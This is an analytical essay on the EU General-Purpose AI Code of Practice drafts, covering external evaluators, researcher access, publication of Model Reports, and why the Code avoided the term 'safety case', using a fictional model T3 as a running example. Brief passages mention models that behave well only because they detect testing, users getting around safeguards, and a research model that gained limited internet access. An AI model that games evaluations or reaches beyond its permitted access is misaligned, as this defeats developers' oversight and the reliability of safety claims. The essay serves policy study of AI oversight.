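
Sub-Measure 13.6 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on "independent assessment" of the company's methods, did not specify who the assessor would be. Since Measure 22 required the company to publish the report, the assessor could have been a university laboratory or a competitor.

Sub-Measure 13.7 also required the company to include the results of a review of everything covered by the preceding provisions. The review had to cover any cost-benefit analysis, and at higher tiers of severity the reviewer had to come from outside the company. If Tarnwell had argued that T3's benefits to defenders outweighed a 2 per cent annual chance of a €5 billion attack, an outside reviewer would have had to examine the basis for the 2 per cent figure. No later text requires an outsider to review the report itself, so this one-sentence provision is the nearest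 the Code came to the scrutiny that a safety case normally receives.

Under Measure 17, companies were to let independent experts assess the model's risks and mitigations "as appropriate" throughout its life. Sub-Measure 17.1 called for bodies such as the AI Office and third-party evaluators to do "sufficient" testing before deployment. One purpose was to assure people outside the company, which a company's own tests can't do well.

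The Chairs knew that the qualifiers left much open. In the question boxes under Measure 17, they asked when testing before deployment would be counterproductive and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

### The dispute over mandatory testing

According to the Chairs' notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements and others thought the whole commitment should be voluntary. Providers objected that the field of evaluators was still young and that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and they feared it would be a disguised form of approval. Other participants continued to call for "sufficient, mandatory external testing before deployment".

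The Chairs compromised in Measure 16.1 by deciding risk by risk whether a company needed outside assessors. A company had to bring in qualified assessors if it couldn't show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the tests required information sensitive to national security. The expertise condition depends on a company recognising what it doesn't know, and a firm with only two biologists may sincerely believe it has enough.

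If a company searched in good faith and found no outside assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and explain this in the Model Report. The Chairs only encouraged companies to have outsiders review the report itself.

They defended the compromise as their reading of Recital 114 of the AI Act, which provides for "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. On that wording, a company can fairly argue that the Act lets it test its own models. The counterargument is that testing by the company alone must sometimes be inappropriate, most obviously for a model more dangerous than anything on the market. Measure 16.1 follows this reading closely.

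Supporters of mandatory testing also gained some requirements. Assessors had to be sufficiently independent of the company, have contracts that protected their impartiality, and be able to report their results independently. The company had to include their reports in the Model Report, subject to a policy on responsible disclosure.

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs reversed the starting point. Measure II.11.1 required outside assessment of every risk the company had identified, unless the model was derived from a safe one or similarly safe. A company's confidence in its own experts no longer excused it. The Chairs then tried to make the stricter rule workable for providers:

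- The duty would begin only on 2 November 2025, because stakeholders still thought there were too few capable evaluators.
- A company could turn away any assessor who refused to protect its confidential information, even if that left it with none.
- A company that found no qualified assessor, after steps such as a public call open for at least two weeks, could go ahead but had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty.

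The Chairs also addressed a worry about the AI Office, which the second draft had named as a possible assessor. They explained that the Office would not necessarily have a role before release and that companies could choose their own assessors. The worry is understandable, since a regulator that tests a model before release can easily seem to be approving it.

In its April comments, Microsoft still asked the Chairs to make outside assessment optional and to encourage it only where a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and a qualified assessor was available. Under the second draft, either of the first two conditions would have been enough to require outside assessment. A large company with its own biologists and security researchers would rarely meet all three.

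On the other side, the think tank interface called mandatory assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process. It defended the measure against what it described as mounting industry opposition, saying it was essential for protecting European citizens and would help European innovation. The claim about innovation bears on the dispute over immaturity, because if no company has to hire evaluators, few people have a reason to become evaluators, and the field can stay immature indefinitely. But a legal duty can't produce experts quickly, especially in subjects such as pathogens, where training takes years. A grace period was a reasonable answer to both points, though eight months from the draft to the deadline was short.

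Critics of the industry disagreed about whether the third draft improved the rules on outside review. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, thought the Chairs had considerably weakened the Code's safeguards overall since the first draft, but it welcomed changes that "make it harder for providers to self-exclude from independent external assessment". Küsters complained that the Chairs had severely restricted external audits, and that this would favour dominant companies because they can more easily do audits internally.

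The Ada Lovelace Institute was right about how the rule changed from the second draft, since a company could no longer avoid outside assessors by pointing to its own experts. Küsters's view is stronger when the comparison is with the first draft, which called for testing before deployment and listed no exceptions. The third draft also supports the concern about dominant firms, but for a different reason. To claim that a new model was similarly safe to an older one, a company needed enough information about the older model. The Chairs assumed it had this for its own models and for fully open-source ones. An established company could therefore compare a new model with its own from the previous year, while a newcomer would have to find a suitable open-source model or hire assessors.

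### What outside evaluators do under the final text

Samwald and colleagues kept outside testing as the default. Under Appendix 3.5, independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the company fails to appoint anyone suitable. The grace period is gone, but the exception for a failed search has much the same effect and no end date.

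But the scope narrowed. The third draft had called for "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", and interface had understood the measure to include an independent review of how the company manages risk. The final text requires only the evaluations. Tarnwell's outside evaluators might repeat the attack on the 40 simulated networks and confirm that T3, with its safeguards on, gets into nine. They don't have to consider whether a week of expert testing was enough or whether ten points is a sensible margin, although those are the weakest parts of Tarnwell's argument.

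Under Measure 8.1, a company must also arrange internal assurance about its risk processes, and external assurance "as appropriate". The assurance providers check how the company works in general and report to its supervisory body. They would not normally check the reasoning about one model.

Within their narrower job, the evaluators have strong rights. The company must give them access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings, along with enough time, computing power and engineering support. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Microsoft had objected in February that such expectations went far beyond what companies normally gave outside evaluators, so the industry got less than it asked for on resources.

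If Tarnwell wants to release T3 on Monday 1 March 2027, the suggested 20 business days of testing would have to start by 1 February. The final text's example of an early search is a public call lasting 20 business days, which would have to open by 4 January. That schedule leaves no time to choose between applicants or sign contracts, and it doesn't allow for public holidays. Tarnwell should therefore start in autumn 2026, before it knows exactly what T3 will be able to do.

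A company that would prefer not to have outside evaluators could benefit from starting late. It might publish a call with unattractive terms, receive no good applications, and use the exception. It would have to justify this in the Model Report and allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Suppose Tarnwell adds 5 points to its 10-point margin for this reason. The expert testers' score of 22.5 per cent then becomes 37.5, still well below the tier at 50, so the lack of outside evaluators doesn't change the result. The extra 5 points change it only if Tarnwell is already being careful, for example by starting from the top of the confidence interval. That is about 38 per cent, so the total would be 53 and the argument would fail.

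Independence is another difficulty. The final text defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The rule is sensible, but in a young field a small evaluation firm may have only one or two large customers. If Tarnwell provides 80 per cent of a firm's income, it is hard to call that firm independent, yet it may be the only one that knows how to run the test.

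Under Measure 7.4, the company must include these evaluators' reports, or links to them, in its Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators also keep control over publication of their findings. The Chairs had introduced similar wording in the third draft to respect existing agreements. However, the company helps to write these agreements, so a strict confidentiality clause could keep an unfavourable report out of the file that goes to the AI Office. The Office might still learn of the report from Tarnwell's account of its decision, which must cover the evaluators' input, and could then use its legal powers to demand a copy.

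### Researchers who test the model after release

Few respondents objected to testing after release in the first draft, so the Chairs mainly filled in the details in the second. Measure 16.2 included a safe harbour, meaning protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. Under the provisional targets, researchers would get access within 30 days of asking and could publish after giving the company 60 days' notice.

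The disagreement was about the second draft's call for "non-restrictive" access to models on the market. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise alternatives such as bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. The Chairs compromised in the third draft. Companies could provide access through their programming interfaces and set stricter criteria for researchers who wanted a version without certain safeguards, but they would have to offer free research credits.

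Measure 3.5 of the final text requires companies to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe or safer for that risk. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning where it is available. The company may not take legal or technical action against them for publishing, as long as they follow rules such as not disrupting the service. It can delay publication for at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk.

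These researchers have a clearer right to publish than the evaluators who test before release. But they start after the public is exposed, and they may have to work without seeing the argument they are testing. Suppose a researcher gets T3 into 25 of 40 networks she built herself. This might refute Tarnwell's report, or her networks might be easier to break into. To find out, she would need to know what Tarnwell's networks were like and why Tarnwell thought them realistic.

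### From publishing reports to publishing summaries

She could have looked this up if the Chairs had kept the first draft's rule on publication, but they loosened it in every later text.

| Text | What the company publishes | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| First draft (22) | Its Framework and reports | Anything that would substantially increase systemic risk; sensitive commercial information, if disclosure would do harm out of proportion to its benefit to society |
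| Second draft (21) | Its Framework, and its Model Reports "or similar documents" | The same |
| Third draft (II.16, II.7.7) | Information relevant to public understanding of the risks, where necessary for assessing and mitigating them | For security measures, essentially the same |
| Final text (10.2) | Summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, if and as far as necessary to assess or mitigate the risks | Anything that would make safeguards less effective; sensitive commercial information |

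In the first draft, the Chairs argued that publication would help outsiders, including businesses that build on the models, understand and reduce the risks. They thought this especially important because the science of assessing AI risks was so young. Providers were using much the same fact to argue against mandatory testing. But if there are few qualified evaluators, it makes sense to let as many people as possible look for mistakes.

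The Chairs also had doubts. In the questions under Measure 22, they asked what kinds of openness might increase risks, and how burdensome publication would be for companies that already published model and system cards, which describe a model and, often, its safety tests.

Providers objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. They had a good legal point, because the Act expressly requires providers to publish a summary of training content, while none of the four duties in Article 55 mentions publication. In the second draft, the Chairs wrote that they had eased the rule by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The second draft did ease the rule by allowing a model or system card to replace the Model Report.

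The last two texts require publication only if it is necessary for assessing or mitigating risks. This condition may be a response to the legal objection, because it ties publication to what Article 55 does require. Unfortunately, it also lets the company decide first whether publication is necessary, and the company has the most to lose from an embarrassing report. The AI Office could disagree, but Samwald and colleagues give no examples of when publication would be necessary.

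Security and confidentiality are reasons to cut different material. A detailed account of how the testers got round T3's safeguards would help criminals do the same, so Tarnwell should remove it. The result alone, nine networks out of 40, gives an attacker little help, and readers need it to judge the argument. The Chairs tried to make a similar distinction for security measures in Measure II.7.7 of the third draft, which required public copies to describe those measures in as much detail as possible without making them less effective.

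Commercial confidentiality is harder to judge from outside. The first two drafts allowed a company to withhold a secret only if the damage from revealing it was disproportionate to the benefit for society, so it had to reveal some secrets that bore on serious risks. The final text dropped this comparison, so Tarnwell could treat the design of its 40 test networks as commercially sensitive and remove it without considering how useful the information would be to anyone else.

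None of this applies to the version sent to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Confidentiality weakens the case for omitting information from the Office's copy, but it doesn't help the public. If the Office misses a flaw in the argument, there may be nobody else able to notice it.

### What a reader could reconstruct from a summary

Under the final text, the published summary of a Model Report must include at least high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations. Tarnwell could meet this minimum by truthfully reporting on one page, for example, that it assessed T3 for cyber offence and three other risks, that T3 broke into some simulated networks, that its safeguards reduced the number considerably, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

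A reader could not use that page to rebuild the argument that 22.5 per cent plus a 10-point margin is below the tier at 50. She would need the score, the tier, the size of the margin and the reasons for it, and Tarnwell's grounds for thinking its testers were as good as real attackers. A high-level summary might omit both the score and the tier. Measure 10.2 doesn't require the summary to include any of the reasoning that the Model Report must contain.

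The Chairs noted in December 2024 that companies typically published system cards alongside models of this kind, and one of their provisional targets for the second draft described cards that covered the results of risk assessments and the mitigations in place. A good system card would help an outside reader, but even one that included every score would be mostly evidence, and the reader would have to supply the argument.

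A company that wants readers to check its reasoning can publish more than the Code requires. Measure 7.7 lists a publicly accessible link as one way to give the AI Office the report, so Tarnwell could put everything except the attack methods online and send the Office the complete version separately. This would invite criticism that its competitors could avoid by publishing less, as the Code allows.

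## Why the Code did not ask for a safety case by name

A company could write its Model Report as a safety case, with a top claim, sub-claims and evidence for each, and still comply with every measure of the Code. The Chairs knew the term but never asked for a safety case by name. They gave no reason for this in the drafts or in the statement they published with the final text, and they may never have decided to leave the term out.

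Outsiders can test four plausible explanations: the limits of the AI Act, the vocabulary of risk-management standards, the lack of an accepted method, and a wish to let companies choose their own methods. The evidence is strongest for the lack of an accepted method, though even that explanation is an inference.

### What the drafters knew

In October 2024, the month the Chairs began work, five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) that developers of the most capable AI systems should write safety cases. They explained what a safety case would contain, what it would cost and how regulators might use it. One of the five was Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the Code's working group on governance, so at least one of the Chairs had thought about the method in detail before the first draft came out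 on 14 November.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical mitigation, knew the idea too. Buhl and colleagues cite him among the academics interested in safety cases for AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research for governments. That report takes its definition of a safety case partly from the GovAI paper, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering.

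Buhl and colleagues also discussed the EU, where the law already required developers to manage the risks of their systems. They described two ways a regulator could check that developers had done so. It could set specific rules, such as a list of compulsory tests, or it could let developers choose their methods and use safety cases to judge whether they had done enough. They thought safety cases suited the industry better because rules for AI are hard to write and quickly go out of date, developers know far more than regulators, and only a handful of well-funded companies would have to comply.

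Some of the paper's ideas resemble parts of the Code. The paper separates a company's general safety framework from the safety case for one system, much as the Code separates the Framework from the Model Report. In the paper's sample safety case, the developer allowed for a year of expected improvement after release and had to write a new case once the system had used up that allowance. The Code's safety margins, and its rule about updating a report when a listed condition occurs, serve similar purposes. But engineers were using margins and expiry conditions long before 2024, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Chairs borrowed from the paper. There is also no record that Anderljung or Bengio proposed the term to the other Chairs.

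### No public argument about the term

No one is known to have published a comment asking the Chairs to require safety cases, or not to require them. Microsoft's two papers, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, contain many detailed objections but never mention safety cases.

Microsoft accepted that providers should write a Model Report on each model's risks for the AI Office, but disputed how often and how early they should do so.

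Someone may well have asked for safety cases in private, since the public record is thin. The form for the opening consultation, which the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) filled in, told respondents that the AI Office would publish a summary based on aggregated data and would not quote them directly. Most of the later written submissions never became public either, and workshop participants could not attribute what they heard. But companies and think tanks openly published arguments against each other over compulsory outside testing, and nothing similar happened over the term "safety case".

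### The limits of the AI Act

The Chairs could only specify duties that the Act already contained. In their statement at the start of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they didn't say which measures they would otherwise have written differently. Their one example of a gap in the law was whistleblower protection, which is unrelated to the form of the Model Report.

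Microsoft also made legal objections to the draft's copyright section. In its February paper, it accused the Chairs of confusing the Act's enforceable obligations with its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and don't create duties by themselves. It also complained about "reversing the burden of proof" in Measures 2.3 and 2.4, under which providers would have had to demonstrate copyright compliance proactively. Microsoft did not extend this complaint to safety cases, although a safety case also puts the burden of showing safety on the company.

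Microsoft came closer in April, when it cited Recital 114 and wrote that the Act requires providers to assess risks but "does not mandate a specific method for doing so". This doesn't quite contradict its February position, since a recital can help to interpret a duty without creating one. Microsoft was arguing against compulsory outside assessment, but a company could have used the same argument against a compulsory safety case.

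This explanation would also rule out much of what the Chairs wrote. The Act mentions neither safety margins nor a justification for why a model's risk is acceptable, yet the final text requires both. Article 56 allows a code to cover the documentation of risk management. If that is enough to allow a "detailed justification", it is hard to see why calling the same justification a "safety case" would have made it unlawful.

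The law could have mattered less directly. Providers already feared that the Code would introduce an approval requirement by stealth, and using the name of a document that nuclear and offshore regulators approve would have added to that fear. This is a reasonable guess about tactics, but no Chair has said so. A safety case also need not involve approval. Buhl and colleagues describe a version in which developers send their safety cases to a regulator that has no power to block a release.

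The legal constraints are documented, but their effect on the choice of words is an inference. What the Chairs did ask for contradicts the stronger claim that they had no power to ask for a safety case.

### The vocabulary of risk management

Safety cases come from engineering, while the Code's vocabulary comes mostly from risk management, which is also used in banks, hospitals and insurance companies. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs listed writing on AI governance, international approaches and industry best practice among their sources. Recital (d) of the final text allows Signatories to rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects as the Code.

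The influence is visible in Measure 1.2 of the final text, which follows the same sequence of steps as ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. Under both, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against its criteria and then treats the ones it can't accept, though the Code says "mitigate" instead of "treat". This sequence produces a set of decisions about risks and doesn't itself require an argument with claims and sub-claims.

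Readers of the Code have also placed it in the tradition of risk management. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Campos, the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, described the Code as a large improvement on SaferAI's own attempt to combine AI companies' practices with established risk management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the EU rules, lists ISO 42001 among the standards that informed it. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so it is closer to a safety management system than to a safety case.

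But the wish to match standards can't by itself have kept the term out, because safety cases have standards too. These include the British defence standard, a standard for autonomous vehicles from the standards body UL, and a joint ISO and IEC standard on assurance cases. The Chairs could have aligned the Code with any of these.

The chairs may have taken their names for the documents more from the companies than from the standards bodies. Buhl and colleagues counted 16 companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks before an international summit in early 2025, and four that had already done so. Companies were also publishing system cards with their models, but Buhl and colleagues wrote that there was "still little clarity" about what safety cases would look like for frontier AI. The chairs had a few weeks to write a first draft, and they could work from real frameworks and system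 cards but only from sketches of safety cases. I would give this explanation more weight than the one based on standards, though it too is an inference.

### No accepted method

The best evidence of what any of the Chairs thought about safety cases in 2024 is a paper Anderljung co-wrote, published only weeks before the first draft of the Code. In it, Buhl and colleagues called the methodology early-stage and warned decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until it was more robust. They added that regulators "may also want to delay using safety cases" until they could tell developers clearly what to expect.

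The paper also explains what was missing. Following earlier work by Clymer and colleagues, the authors describe four ways to argue that a powerful AI system is safe enough:

- **Inability:** the system isn't capable of causing serious harm, even if it or its users try.
- **Control:** the system may be capable of it, but safeguards around the system prevent the harm.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but reliably doesn't.
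- **Deference:** other AI systems have verified that it won't.

In 2024, developers knew roughly how to make an inability argument. They tested a model for a dangerous ability and compared the result with a threshold. The tests had flaws and the thresholds were debatable, but people could check the work. The other three kinds of argument had no well-established methods. Users kept finding ways around safeguards, and a sufficiently capable model might behave well only because it detected that it was being tested.

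An inability argument stops working just when the risk becomes serious. Tarnwell's invented model T3 was already at that point, so the company had to argue from its safeguards. A rule requiring every company to produce a full safety case would have been fairly easy to meet for weak models, but would have demanded something experimental for the strongest ones, which are the reason for the rule.

Developers were far from being able to show that a model meets the paper's sample target, which defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Experience alone could never show it. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* years, a rough statistical rule puts the upper limit on the annual rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at 3 divided by *n*, so getting down to one in ten million would take 30 million years without a disaster.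 Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, and they handle it by estimating how often each pump, valve and operator in a plant fails and combining the estimates. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, because nobody understands its internal parts well enough to say what it would mean for one of them to fail. The paper offers the number only as an illustration and predicts that the first safety cases will use vaguer, qualitative targets.

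Others agreed that the science was young. Microsoft called evaluation science and standards "nascent" in its April paper, though its argument was about outside assessors. In recital (f) of the final text, Signatories recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

Immaturity doesn't explain everything. Buhl and colleagues also told developers not to wait for better methods, because people would only develop the methods by writing safety cases, and they wanted governments to encourage this. The Chairs still asked for a chain of reasoning in December 2024. A company that can't build a sound safety case for its model can't write a sound justification under Measure 7.2 either, because the subject is just as difficult whatever the document is called. Immaturity can explain why the Chairs set no standard for how good the argument had to be, and it may explain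 why they avoided a term that would have led readers to expect one. I think immaturity is the most likely of the four explanations, but no Chair has drawn the connection in public.

### Freedom to choose methods

Microsoft asked in February for more "outcome oriented" measures, so that companies could choose the best way to reach a given level of safety. The Chairs partly met this request by dropping their numerical targets. Under Recital (f), which goes further, a provider's approach merits consideration for wider adoption if the provider can show that it achieves equal or better safety by other, more efficient means.

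Freedom of method is one of the main reasons people use safety cases, so a wish not to impose a method probably doesn't explain why the Chairs avoided them. The comparison below condenses the one in the GovAI paper.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who works out which practices are good enough | The regulator | The developer |
| When technology changes | Rules can go out of date and are slow to replace | The developer can change its argument |
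| Consistency | Much the same test for everyone | Depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Outsiders' ability to check | Rules are usually public and fairly short | Cases may be long, technical and partly secret |
| Regulator's main expense | Writing the rules and keeping them current | Reviewing each case |

A preference for flexibility should therefore have made the Chairs more inclined to ask for safety cases. That preference could explain their decision only if they thought the term implied a fixed format, such as the diagrams some engineers use to lay out an argument. The British definition doesn't require a particular format, and Anderljung at least would have known that.

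The Code already has the drawbacks in the right-hand column, because companies write their own criteria and the AI Office has to judge each justification on its merits. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats therefore differ, which makes their results difficult to compare. The providers' documents also tend to neglect special arrangements such as trusted-access programmes, in which selected users get a version of the model that others don't.

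### Who uses the term now

The term has spread much further among AI companies than in EU documents. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024.

OpenAI started using the term later but has gone into more detail. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, during a pause in training its most capable models after an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company wrote that structured safety documentation, ideally at the level of a safety case, should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would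 be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each new level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new arrangements. These include safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before it is released.

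OpenAI is thus using safety cases for stages at which the Code doesn't require any report. The two systems overlap at the last stage, release, where OpenAI could presumably reuse much of one document in the other. But an internal safety case has different readers from a report under the Code. OpenAI's staff decide whether it is good enough, and the company chooses how much the public learns about it.

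OpenAI's decision weakens the idea that companies would have found the term "safety case" unacceptable. It does not prove that the Chairs could have asked for safety cases in 2024, because it came two years later, from a company that still describes them as something to work towards.

The EU's vocabulary hasn't changed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a study of how to interpret Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for risk. It divides these responsibilities into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also compares the Code with best practice in other safety-critical industries, where safety cases are common, but the Commission's summary of the study doesn't use the term. It is not established whether the European standards bodies use it in their work on the AI Act. Their choice could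 matter more than the Chairs' did, since a harmonised standard for general-purpose models would give companies another way to show compliance.

### What the name would have added

The best argument for naming safety cases is that engineers have spent decades working out what makes one good. According to Buhl and colleagues, a reviewer's basic questions are whether the sub-claims, if true, imply the main claim and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. The reviewer also assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The Code contains none of this, so if the AI Office and a company disagree about whether a justification is "detailed", they have only the ordinary meaning of the word and whatever guidance the Office has issued. A reference to safety cases would have let the Office point to existing textbooks and examples.

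Experienced reviewers also exist, in British nuclear, offshore and rail regulation among other places, and the EU has some experience of its own. The European Rail Agency recognises three ways of showing that a railway risk is acceptable, roughly following accepted guidelines, comparing the system with a similar one, and estimating the risk directly. Buhl and colleagues based their categories of argument on these. The Code's test for models that are "similarly safe" to an older one is a version of the comparison, so a rail safety assessor would recognise at least that part of a Model Report. The AI Office has so far concentrated on outside evaluators who test models, which is a different skill from judging whether a test result justifies a conclusion. It held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified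 independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

A safety case would also have exposed some decisions that a Model Report can leave implicit. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies have to decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is a fair description of the decision to stop testing, but it overstates the broader problem a little, since the Code's final text makes companies justify their criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what companies choose. A well-made safety case would also make some of them visible, because a reviewer could point to a missing step in the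 argument, such as why one week of expert testing was enough.

However, a safety case can give false assurance. The Nimrod aircraft already had one when it caught fire and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for some 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. It missed the design flaw behind the fire. An AI company that has released six models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption about the seventh. The term "safety case" would make things worse, because a regulator or journalist who reads it may imagine the kind of scrutiny that a nuclear plant gets.

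Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in older industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare. They also warn that if nobody solves the problems of method and review, using safety cases for AI may be inadvisable, since the conclusions could be unreliable and biased and people could rely on them too much.

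The practical difficulty with safety cases is reviewing them. The Chairs wrote in their statement that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Suppose a proper review of one safety case takes three people two months, or half a person-year. Reviewing 30 models would then take 15 people a year, and reviewing 300 would take 150, more than the whole unit at the size the Chairs wanted. The Model Report has the same problem, but calling it a safety case would have amounted to a public promise that someone would review it properly.

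It is also less certain than it looks that the name would have brought known standards with it, because AI researchers have started to use the term in their own way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain that work on safety cases for AI alignment, which means getting systems to act as their developers intend, rarely gives enough attention to a basic part of traditional practice. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, not only to justify a decision at the end. If the Chairs had written "safety case" into the Code, companies could have taken it to mean either the engineers' version or the newer one, which would have been less work.

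I think leaving out the name "safety case" did little harm, but the Chairs also left out some of the practice, which matters more, above all the duty to look for the best objections to one's own argument and answer them. The Commission could still add that duty, with or without the name. The Chairs recommended in their statement that the Commission review and update the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in the summer of 2027. By then OpenAI will have been writing safety cases for more than half a year, and the AI Office could ask to see some.
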